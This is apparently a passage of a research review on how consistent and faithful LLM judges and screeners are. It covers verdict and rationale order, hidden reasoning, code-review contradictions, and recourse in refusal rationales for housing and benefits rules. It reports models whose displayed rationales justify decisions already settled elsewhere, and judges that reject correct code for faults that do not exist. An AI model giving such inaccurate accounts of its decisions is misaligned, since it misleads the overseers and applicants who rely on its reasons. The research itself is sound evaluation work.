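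In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) counted rationales that contradicted their verdicts. Five models judged whether short Python functions met a written requirement. The functions came from three sets of programming tasks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with a correct and a buggy version for each task. One prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a brief explanation. A longer prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

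GPT-4o then read each verdict with its explanation and marked the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. It was instructed to check only whether the explanation supported the verdict, not whether the code was correct. The counts below combine contradictory and unclear pairs. The percentages are estimates because Jin and Chen report counts without a denominator. Their error rates imply 164 tasks in HumanEval, just over 500 in MBPP and 40 in QuixBugs, with two versions of each task.

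| Model | Tasks | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 11 (3%) | 17 (5%) |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 10 (1%) | 17 (2%) |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 44 (13%) | 23 (7%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 141 (13%) | 97 (9%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 0 | 8 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 60 (6%) | 89 (8%) |
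| Llama 3.1 8B | QuixBugs | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | QuixBugs | 2 (3%) | 18 (23%) |

Asking for a fix made most of these models less consistent, but Gemini became more consistent on the two larger sets. GPT-4o's low counts should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o also graded its own explanations.

In 93 percent of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected the code while its explanation supported accepting it. Gemini did the opposite in 88 percent of its contradictions, accepting the code while describing defects. Jin and Chen conclude that the longer prompts made GPT-4o's verdicts more conservative without giving it concrete reasons for rejection.

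But GPT-4o rejected nearly 90 percent of the code it saw under these prompts, so most of its contradictions would fall on rejections even if they were equally likely with either verdict. The last two columns below therefore estimate the share of each verdict that came with a contradictory explanation. The estimates use the published error rates and assume that the contradiction counts cover both prompts and all three sets of tasks.

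| Model | Contradictions | "Yes" with a negative explanation | Share of all "yes" verdicts contradicted | Share of all "no" verdicts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 72% | 15% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73% | 33% | 1% |

On this estimate, GPT-4o has no strong tendency in either direction. Llama accepted only about 215 of nearly 3,000 pieces of code, and about 72 of those acceptances came with an explanation of what was wrong. The format may partly explain this, because the longer prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no". A model that gave one after a "yes" was filling in a step meant for describing faults.

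### Auditing critiques against single criteria

Zhang, Li and their co-authors also used a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, to audit each judge's explanation. The auditor was given the answer, the criterion, the explanation and the verdict. It accepted a "true" verdict only if the explanation supported every required part of the criterion, and a "false" verdict only if the explanation identified at least one part that was missing or wrong. It marked explanations as inconsistent if they were too vague to justify the verdict.

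Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers from two sources in two subjects, giving eight settings. In seven of them, true-or-false verdicts matched their explanations more often than scores from 0 to 10 did. The scores matched less often even though the auditor's instructions allowed "small reasonable variation" in how a number summarized the text, which supports the idea that a score is harder to tie to an explanation.

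Asking for all the criteria in one call made Qwen's explanations much less consistent with its verdicts, while the results for GPT-OSS-20B were mixed. Consistency was higher in seven of eight settings when the verdict came before the explanation.

More consistent judges were not always more useful. When Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts to train other models, scores led to better results than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because scores distinguish between answers that would otherwise tie.

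### Inferring the verdict from the rationale alone

An auditor that sees the verdict may read a vague explanation as supporting it. Mikhailov and colleagues avoided this by hiding the verdict. They gave each rationale to their entailment model along with three statements: response A is better, response B is better, or the two are equally good. The statement with the highest probability became the implied verdict. *Self-consistency* is the rate at which the implied verdict matches the judge's actual one, averaged equally over the three possible verdicts so that the most frequent one doesn't dominate.

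Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest self-consistency of the twelve judges, at 86.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, at 60.1 percent. Rationales written by people scored 82.7 percent against the writers' own choices. People presumably contradict themselves in far fewer than 17 percent of cases, so most of the shortfall from 100 percent is probably due to errors by the entailment model.

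The entailment model's errors make it risky to compare judges. Its agreement with human readers was 72 percent overall but ranged from 54 percent on Qwen3-32B's rationales to 95 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro's, based on 24 to 39 rationales per judge. Part of Gemini's lead may therefore be due to its rationales being easier for the entailment model to read.

The entailment model also depended on explicit statements of preference. In one rationale, Gemini wrote that response B was better because it focused on what sets a survey tool apart from its competitors. After that sentence was removed, the rationale still criticized response A, but the entailment model gave all three statements a probability near zero and defaulted to A. In Yoruba it failed even on explicit statements. Thirteen human rationales called response B the best in every respect, and the model classified all of them as favoring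 A. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore left Yoruba out of their averages.

Human readers found fewer mismatches than the entailment model did. Without seeing the responses or the verdict, they recovered the judge's verdict from about 86 percent of the rationales. In about half of the remaining cases, they could not tell which response the rationale favored, and their notes mention ungrammatical Norwegian and Urdu. They flagged reasoning that conflicted with the rationale's stated conclusion in only 1.8 percent of cases. Vague or garbled text was therefore more common than open self-contradiction, at least in this sample of English, Norwegian and Urdu.

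### Consistent rationales for wrong verdicts

A rationale can match its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. When verdicts disagreed with the human preference, annotators inferred the judge's choice from 87 percent of the rationales and the human's choice from 2 percent. When verdicts were correct, they inferred the judge's choice from 85 percent. A reader who checked only whether the rationale supported the verdict could not have told correct verdicts from wrong ones.

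"Wrong" here means the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose choice a second person reviewed. Some of these preferences are matters of taste, and a judge may have had a sound reason that the annotator did not mention.

Code gives a firmer standard because tests can show whether a function works. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rationales that models wrote when they rejected correct code. In 48 percent, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a counterexample, and in another 14 percent it claimed that the code broke a requirement the task never stated. Most of these rationales fit their verdicts, but the faults they described did not exist.

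Jin and Chen then tested such claims by running the code. When a model rejected a function and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions. If both passed the tests and behaved the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and the software changed the verdict to yes. On MBPP, this lowered the average share of correct programs that the models rejected from 69.0 to 28.9 percent. It also let a few more buggy programs through. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted none before the change and 1.8 percent after it.

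A correct verdict can also come with a consistent but mistaken diagnosis. One function was supposed to count the digits in a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model correctly rejected it and predicted that it would give wrong results, but attributed the bug to missing logic instead of a wrong value. A programmer who followed this explanation might add code instead of changing one number. Across the three sets of tasks, GPT-4o's explanations for correct rejections matched the symptom in 95 to 100 percent of cases and the type of bug in 58 to 71 percent.

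A rationale can include an argument for the other outcome without contradicting its verdict. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) had six models rule on disputes between an AI assistant and a grader checking its work. In one dispute, a patient's dose had risen from 15 mg to 20 mg, and the assistant proposed 25 mg. The assistant had to name the "previous dose" to return to if the patient reacted badly. The right answer was 20 mg, but the patient's form labeled 15 mg as the previous dose, and the grader insisted on 15 mg.

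The models ruled wrongly in 2,383 of 12,600 trials, and a separate language model classified their rationales. In 1,128 of the wrong rulings (47 percent), the rationale stated the correct interpretation and then set it aside, almost always in favor of the label on the form. One rationale acknowledged that returning to the current dose would be right in practice but still sided with the grader, which is poor judgment but doesn't contradict the verdict.

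Only 34 cases had a wrong verdict even though the rationale treated the correct interpretation as decisive. These cases are the closest to a real contradiction. A detector that flagged every rationale containing a good argument for the other side would have raised more than a thousand false alarms. To avoid this, an auditor has to identify which argument the rationale treats as decisive and compare it with the label.

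## Explaining before or after deciding

A model that returns a rationale and a verdict in one reply has to write one of them first. Researchers were comparing the two orders well before companies used language models for screening. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) credits both orders to Camburu and colleagues, whose 2018 e-SNLI dataset added human-written explanations to pairs of sentences labeled for whether one implies the other. In 2022, Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues found that models solve math and other reasoning problems much better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, but screening and judging don't always benefit in the same way.

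### The two orders as probabilities

Let x be the prompt, including the résumé, r the rationale and y the verdict. A model that explains and then decides produces the pair with probability

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

A model that decides and then explains produces it with probability

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

In explain-then-decide, the model generates the rationale from the prompt alone, then the verdict from the prompt and that rationale. One run's rationale may focus on a missing degree and another's on good project work, and this difference can change the verdict. It has no effect if p(y | x, r) is the same for every rationale the model is likely to write.

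In decide-then-explain, the model writes its verdict before its rationale, so the rationale cannot have caused the verdict. Once "reject" is in the text, the model is far more likely to give reasons for rejection, even if it was unlikely to sample "reject". Some rationales still contradict the verdict they follow.

A joint distribution over rationales and verdicts can be factored with either one first, and the overall rejection rate is the same both ways. But a company that swaps the order in its prompt changes the joint distribution, because nothing makes the model's next-token estimates under the two prompts agree. The request for an explanation is also part of x, so it can shift a verdict that comes before the explanation.

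### One applicant, two rejection rates

Suppose an invented applicant is close to the line for a software job. If the model explains first, its rationale takes one of three directions:

| Main point of the rationale | Probability | Chance of rejection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is slightly short | 50% | 90% |
| Evidence of SQL is thin | 30% | 60% |
| Project work is strong | 20% | 10% |

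The overall rejection rate is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.65

Suppose the same model has to give its verdict first, and the logit for "reject" is 2.2 higher than for "shortlist". At a temperature of 1, it rejects the applicant in 90 percent of runs. The résumé and the hiring rule are the same, but the rejection rate is 65 percent when the model explains first and 90 percent when it decides first.

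The verdict is also less stable when the rationale comes first. Two runs disagree 45.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), compared with 18 percent when the verdict comes first. If the company could hold the rationale fixed, two runs would disagree 27 percent of the time on average, so variation in the rationale accounts for the other 18.5 points.

Explaining first can also make verdicts more consistent. Suppose that, without explaining first, a model would be equally likely to accept or reject another applicant. If every rationale mentions that the applicant falls short of a firm three-year rule, and 95 percent of those rationales lead to rejection, the chance that two runs disagree falls from 50 to 9.5 percent. The effect depends on whether the rationales converge on one ground or support different verdicts.

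The recorded reasons also differ. When the model explains first, it comments favorably on the projects in a fifth of runs and usually then answers "shortlist". When it decides first, it has to justify a rejection in nine runs out of ten, and it will probably say little about the projects in those runs. A recruiter who read the files would form a different impression of the same applicant depending on the order used.

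At temperature zero, the model in this example would take the most probable path and reject the applicant whether it explained or decided first. But a small change to the prompt could make the projects the most probable topic, which would probably reverse the verdict under explain-then-decide.

### The output format decides the order

A model may write its decision before its rationale even when it is instructed to reason first. *BoRP* (2026), which concerns automatic scoring of conversations, contains a prompt with instructions to formulate a one-sentence rationale and then assign a score based on it. But the same prompt requires a single line of output with the score before the rationale. The model therefore writes the score first, unless it reasons beforehand in text that the user doesn't see.

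Software that collects replies in a fixed form can have the same effect. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 51 percent of hard math problems when it had to reply in JSON without a set structure, about 9 points fewer than when it reasoned freely. When it had to reply through a function call, a form that a program reads directly, it filled in the fields without any reasoning and solved 10 percent. Résumé screening needs fewer intermediate steps than hard math, so the loss would probably be smaller. But if a company collects only a verdict through such a form, the model gives no rationale first, even if the prompt asks it to think carefully.

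### Experiments that swap the order

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models that read both images and text the same prompts, and changed only whether the answer or a short explanation came first. These are the results for the stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, before any extra training. The figures are accuracy, except in the contradictions row, which gives an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall).

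| Task | Explanation first | Answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a picture, easy | 86.2 | 87.8 | 91.5% |
| Questions about a picture, hard | 80.0 | 75.7 | 82.2% |
| Spotting that a sentence contradicts a picture | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1% |
| Matching a caption to one of two images, first image correct | 71.5 | 42.5 | 66.5% |
| Matching a caption to one of two images, second image correct | 55.5 | 82.5 | 71.5% |

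Whether the model explained before or after answering hardly mattered on the easy questions. There were only 70 hard questions, so the gap between the two orders there amounts to three questions. On contradictions, the model did much better when it explained first, and its answers in the two orders matched only 58.1 percent of the time.

The large, opposite changes in the last two rows mostly reflect a shift in the model's position preference. Average accuracy over both rows was about the same, at 63.5 percent with the explanation first and 62.5 percent with the answer first. If every reply named one of the two images, the model picked the first image 58 percent of the time when it explained first and 30 percent when it answered first. An employer who swap-tests a side-by-side screener therefore has to repeat the test after changing where the rationale goes.

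Liang and colleagues argue that if an explanation reflects the reasoning behind an answer, the answer should be the same whether the model explains before or after answering. That inference is doubtful. If explaining first influences the answer, it should change some answers, so complete agreement would suggest that the explanations had no influence. High agreement can also come from a bias toward one option. Their weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, nearly always chose the first image, so when the second image was correct it was right less than 1 percent of the time in both orders, and its answers matched 98.7 percent of the time.

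The measure also includes ordinary variation and formatting problems. When Qwen2.5-VL explained first, it more often broke the required format, for example by answering that none of the options was right. After further training on both orders, its agreement on contradictions rose from 58.1 to 93.5 percent, and most formatting errors disappeared.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained versions of the Qwen1.5 model on Chinese datasets for text classification tasks such as detecting a writer's stance. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 73.4 across five tasks when trained on labels alone, 68.1 when each training example had a rationale after the label, and 61.3 when the rationale came before the label. They attribute part of the drop to training on every token, since a long rationale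 can outweigh a one-word label.

Studies disagree about whether language models used as judges score better when they explain before or after giving a rating. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that writing the analysis first gave better results on 85 percent of its metrics. It attributes the gain to consistency, because ratings written first did not always match the reasons that followed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the opposite with OLMo2-32B, which agreed better with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation. Omitting the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

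The claim about matching is also disputed. In the audit by Zhang, Li and colleagues, explanations usually matched the verdict better when the verdict came first. In principle, either order can produce a good match, since a model can fit a rationale to a verdict it has already given as easily as it can base a verdict on an earlier rationale.

### Rationale first against no rationale

Many experiments leave out the decide-then-explain condition and compare explaining first with giving only a verdict. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of demographic bias in hiring, compares verdicts given after a two- or three-sentence explanation with verdicts given without one. Shi and colleagues omit decide-then-explain when they compare ways of prompting, reasoning that the label comes first whether or not an explanation follows. That is a fair approximation, though it ignores the effect of asking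 for an explanation.

The Korean support-dialogue study, *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had six low-cost models from three providers decide whether a counselor in a support conversation had met a written rule. When the models gave only a verdict, the average kappa between models from different providers was 0.55 for rules in Korean and 0.71 for rules in English. When they gave a rationale first, the averages were 0.64 and 0.78.

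The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning or set it to the lowest level available, so the written rationale was close to the only reasoning the models could do, which may be why it helped. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the models moved toward the right verdict or toward a shared mistake.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether language-model judges contradict themselves, using a swap test on every pair among six answers to a question. Their normal prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When they asked for the verdict alone, most judges were less consistent.

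When the answers were close in quality, the loss depended on the model. Inconsistency rose by 52 percent for Qwen3-30B, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Shi and colleagues also found that reasoning first helps larger models more. They think small models go wrong because they analyze the whole text when the label depends on a few key parts. After one form of training, their smallest model scored 77.0 when it answered directly and 65.5 when it reasoned first. A 7-billion-parameter model without that training did slightly better when it reasoned first, scoring 64.1 rather than 62.9.

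*Behind Aggregate Scores* shows that GPT-4.1 chose between two answers less consistently when it reasoned first. Rerunning the same instructions changed 17.7 to 21.2 percent of outcomes when it reasoned before choosing, compared with 2.0 to 7.0 percent when it returned only a label. Part of this gap comes from other instructions that the label-only version leaves out, such as writing a reference answer first. The comparison is cleaner for the accuracy-first instructions, which never asked for a reference answer. With those instructions, reruns without reasoning changed 2.0 percent of outcomes, about a tenth of the rate with reasoning.

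A judge that calls a tie whenever the answers look close will give consistent verdicts, but they won't be very informative. Under the default instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5 percent with reasoning to 43.5 percent without it. The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it doesn't show whether the model judged better with or without reasoning.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. *Behind Aggregate Scores* compared one judge with itself, and each new rationale can lead that judge to a different decision. The Korean study compared different judges, and a written rationale may lead them to interpret a rule in more similar ways. A screener can become less consistent from run to run and still agree more often with other screeners. An applicant who gets a single run is exposed to that inconsistency even if screeners agree more with one another.

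Asking for more explanation doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical explanation. The one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the choices of an ideally rational decision-maker, but the mathematical one often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away with both.

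### How the order changes the reasons

Reasoning before answering can lead a model to apply a different standard. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model judged a statement about an image correctly when it answered first and wrongly when it reasoned first, although it recognized the relevant objects both times. In one, the model reasoned that an orange element was attached to a metal pitcher and so didn't count as a separate object. In another, it considered what people typically eat instead of what was in the picture. When the model answered first, its explanations mostly justified the answer by what was visible.

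These examples are selected and show only the harmful direction, but they suggest how a screener could reject someone for reasons the job advertisement never mentioned. For example, a model that reasons before deciding might conclude that freelance work doesn't count toward "three years of experience" and reject the applicant. If it instead decided first and shortlisted the applicant, it would have no reason to mention freelance work.

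One remedy is to set the criteria before the comparisons start. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of contradictory verdicts by 16.1 percent in relative terms. Tapwal and colleagues go further with a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes a short note on each text for each criterion and cites the passages it relies on. The notes are then locked, the judge scores the texts from the notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. In their tests, misleading source labels had much less influence on judges that followed the protocol. The verdict therefore depends on the notes, though a judge could still choose its notes to suit a preference it already has.

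A model can give a sound rationale first and then reach the wrong verdict. In the Korean study, one rule used a double negative to require that a counselor end with a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counselor had summarized the conversation, then ruled that the counselor had broken the rule.

### Models that reason before they answer

If h is the hidden reasoning that many current models write before their visible reply, a reply with the verdict on top and a rationale below it comes about in three steps:

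p(h, y, r | x) = p(h | x) · p(y | x, h) · p(r | x, h, y)

When a model reasons in hidden text before replying, its decision depends on that reasoning, even if the visible reply gives the decision first and the rationale second. The rationale may summarize the hidden reasoning, select from it or give a new justification. For example, a model screening job applicants might write several hundred hidden words weighing an applicant's experience against their SQL skills, reject them over experience, and then display two sentences that mention both along with the applicant's missing degree.

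Putting the rationale first in the visible reply does not restore explain-then-decide, because the model may have already settled on a verdict in its hidden reasoning h. The displayed rationale would then describe a decision already made. The hidden reasoning also varies between runs, so it can change the verdict as a visible rationale can. An auditor who compares only the displayed rationales may find that they match when the hidden reasoning differed, or differ when it was the same.

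Users can't turn this reasoning off in some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* also tested. When the researchers asked it for only a verdict and allowed only a short reply, 34 percent of its verdicts were missing, almost always because the reply, including the reasoning, had reached the length limit.

The effect of more hidden reasoning is unclear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers to 600 difficult exam questions as right or wrong at low or medium reasoning effort. The effort setting changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. But the judges were also given the correct answers and averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, which left extra reasoning little room to improve it. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself somewhat less often at higher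 reasoning settings. Neither study compared the displayed rationale with the hidden reasoning.

The reasoning itself may also, in a sense, come after the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activations could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered those activations to push toward the other choice, the model changed its behavior in as few as 7 percent of cases and as many as 79 percent, depending on the model and the test, and its written reasoning often justified the new choice.

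*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a related pattern in which the model settles on an answer before it reasons, then ignores its reasoning, which is often sound. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes tracking the probability the model gives each possible answer as it writes, to find when its preference stops changing. A company with access to those probabilities could use this method to see whether its screener's choice between "reject" and "shortlist" was still open when the rationale began.

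Both factorizations also assume that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models can instead fill in and revise different parts of a reply over several passes. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such models with prompts that require either the reasoning or the answer at the top. The position of the verdict in such a model's reply does not show whether the model settled it before or after the rationale.

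## Refusals with several independent grounds

Rationales for the same refusal can give different grounds and all be true. In the ten-run résumé case, the applicant lacks the required SQL, experience and degree. If the screener applies the requirements strictly, each gap is enough for a rejection, yet most of the rationales mention only one. An outcome with more than one sufficient cause is *overdetermined*. An applicant who fixes only the gap mentioned in one rationale would still be rejected for the others.

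### A family that fixes the stated problem

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from US public housing in which a family applies with net assets above the limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family. The federal rule (eCFR, *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*) prohibits an agency from renting to a family whose net assets exceed $100,000, or to one that owns a suitable home it has the right to live in and to sell.

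Arunkumar gave the rules, the application and the refusal to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, and asked why the family was refused. Its explanation was that the family's assets exceeded the limit, which ruled out admission regardless of other factors, and it cited the correct regulation. This is all true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

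The second problem may be easier to fix, because the rule exempts any family that is offering its home for sale. A family that knew about both grounds could have listed the home while it dealt with its assets. The regulation in FindLaw's *Notification to applicants* requires agencies to tell refused applicants the basis for the decision, and a letter that mentioned only the assets would state a true basis.

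The example uses the limit in the text of the rule. The federal housing department (HUD, 2024) lists an inflation-adjusted limit of $105,574 for 2026. According to HUD's *Public Housing Agency Compliance Deadline for Sections 102 and 104* (2026), most agencies begin enforcing these restrictions on January 1, 2027.

### When acting on a rationale works

Arunkumar treats an application as a list of facts and the rules as a function that returns "allow" or "deny" for any such list. The request stays fixed, because a student who wants a federal grant gains nothing from learning that an application for something else would succeed.

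A set of facts is *sufficient* if it forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that no longer forces a refusal if any of its facts is removed. The family has two sufficient reasons, {assets} and {home}.

A rationale has *recourse validity* if some change to the facts it cites, with everything else left as it is, would turn the refusal into an approval. Let C be the set of cited facts and R₁, …, Rₙ the sufficient reasons, all without any facts that belong to the request itself. Then

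RV = 1 if and only if C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

A rationale therefore gives recourse only if it cites at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Gemma's rationale has C = {assets}, which contains nothing from the sufficient reason {home}, so its recourse validity is 0.

The proof has two halves. Suppose first that some sufficient reason contains no cited fact. Even if the applicant changes every cited fact, that reason stays intact and forces a refusal by itself. Now suppose that no change to the cited facts reverses the refusal. Then the uncited facts must force it on their own. If we discard uncited facts one at a time until every remaining fact is needed to force the refusal, the remaining facts form a sufficient reason that contains no cited fact.

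A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the general result that the smallest changes that would reverse a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons, and that the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of those changes. Their proof builds on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults in systems. Arunkumar claims no new theory and uses the result to predict when a model's true statement will fail the person who relies on it.

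### Any of these, or all of these

Two true rationales that name different factors can both help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a borrower who could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in a job six months longer. Low income and short employment together form one sufficient reason for the refusal, so changing either one removes it. If one run cites the income and another cites the employment, both rationales point to a change that would get the borrower credit.

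For the family in the housing case, neither fix works without the other. The texts don't reveal this, because "your income is too low" and "your assets are too high" would read the same if either fix were enough. A list of both reasons can be just as ambiguous. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularized explanations of the form "had this been different, you would have been approved", recommends giving people several such changes instead of only the closest one. An applicant needs to make only one of those changes, but has to deal with every independent ground for refusal.

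When each reason for a refusal contains several facts, overlap between the reasons affects whether an applicant can reverse the refusal by acting on just one of them. Suppose a rule refuses anyone who lacks both a degree and experience, and anyone who lacks both a degree and a reference. An applicant with none of the three has two sufficient reasons for refusal, but getting a degree would defeat both. A rationale that gives either reason in full therefore includes enough information to reverse the refusal. If the reasons have no facts in common, a rationale that gives only one of them does not.

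Facts about the request can create or remove such overlaps. One of Arunkumar's rule sets blocks software that asks for unrestricted access to the machine it runs on, but only if the software is new rather than an update. Each sufficient reason for refusal therefore includes the fact that the request is not an update. If the developer could change that fact, every reason would fail at once. But a developer launching new software can't turn it into an update, so addressing any single reason would not reverse the refusal.

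### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar rewrote seven sets of real rules as programs. Two came from examples for Cedar, a language for writing access permissions, and two from Gatekeeper, which checks software before it runs on a company's servers. The other three cover food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid and public housing. Each program uses 5 to 10 facts, few enough to test every combination.

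| Rule system | Refusals | With two or more sufficient reasons | Of these, no single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, shared documents | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Cedar, code repositories | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, approved sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Gatekeeper, unrestricted access | 276 | 56 | 100% |
| SNAP | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |

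In six of the seven systems, when several reasons for a refusal apply, a single correct reason almost never gives the user recourse. The code-repository rules are the exception because their sufficient reasons all involve the same fact about the user's role.

These counts give every combination of facts equal weight, so a rare conviction counts as much as a common income problem, and the counts don't show how often real applicants face several grounds. For the same reason, the study probably overstates how many refusals cannot be remedied. eCFR's *Admission* includes permanent bars, such as one for a household member convicted of making methamphetamine in federally assisted housing. When Arunkumar held such unchangeable facts fixed, 86 percent of the public-housing refusals with several reasons had no remedy. In those cases, a model giving an honest rationale would tell the family that reapplying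 is pointless, but the study did not measure whether models do so.

### What 20 models wrote

For each system, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. The 20 models ranged from open ones with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model answered each of its prompts five times, but the larger models were given only the 210 cases with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the policy, the request and the decision, with an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The study produced 141,750 rationales in total.

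A language model then listed the facts that each rationale gave as reasons, and the program checked whether any change to them would reverse the refusal. On 200 rationales that the author labeled by hand, the program's recourse verdict matched the author's 95 percent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the program found recourse where the author had found none.

When a refusal had several reasons, checks of correctness could not identify the rationales that gave recourse. One such check, fidelity, tests whether a rationale gives a reason that the program recorded for the refusal. Arunkumar measured how well fidelity separated rationales that gave recourse from those that didn't, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rationale that gave recourse scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. With several reasons,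 fidelity had an AUROC of 0.49 across all 20 models. With a single reason, it had an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models, because stating the true reason is then all that recourse requires.

The hitting-set result predicts this failure. A rationale that states one of four independent grounds passes a correctness check as easily as one that states all four. In public housing cases with several grounds for refusal, the 11 smallest models named a true ground in 99 percent of cases but gave recourse in 20 percent. Across all models, 37 percent of the rationales that stated at least one ground in full would have left the person refused even if they had fixed every stated ground.

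Language model judges had the same difficulty when asked about correctness. Three of them rated 84 to 89 percent of a sample of rationales 4 or 5 out of 5 for giving true reasons, and these ratings separated useful from useless rationales with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A company without an exact check would have trouble knowing whether its judge was reliable.

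### More grounds, more failures

The five frontier models gave recourse in 92 to 99 percent of the cases with several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44 to 97 percent, and smaller ones from 23 to 70 percent. Four open models scored between 40 and 77 percent with little or no hidden reasoning, and more of it raised their scores to between 89 and 99 percent.

Every group did worse as the grounds multiplied:

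| Sufficient reasons | Cases | Smaller open models | Same models, asked for every rule | Frontier models | Facts that must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 102 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 |
| Three | 50 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 |
| Four or more | 34 | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 |

When there were four or more reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave recourse in 76 percent of cases. At a higher reasoning setting, Sonnet reached 93 percent and Luna 88 percent, but Haiku only 78 percent. The bottom row is based on 34 cases, so small differences between models in that row mean little.

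The fourth column shows the effect of adding one sentence that asked the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. The sentence raised recourse validity for all 14 open models that started below 90 percent, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The frontier models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The smaller models' rationales became longer and less precise. They cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for 10 of the 11 models, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. Recourse validity doesn't penalize irrelevant facts, and a rationale that cited every fact in the application would nearly always score 1, so Arunkumar also reports precision.

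Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change barely changed the results for the three small models that Arunkumar tried it on. The same three averaged 95 percent when the prompt listed every sufficient reason that the program had computed. Access to the rules matters too. When Gemma-4-31B saw only the request and the decision, its score fell from 97 to 58 percent, and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing.

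Companies may have reasons not to list every ground for a refusal. Arunkumar acknowledges that a full list can help an attacker probe an access policy, and Barocas and colleagues argue that firms will resist methods that eventually reveal their whole model. Neither concern matters much for public housing, where the rules are already public.

### Advice that still fails

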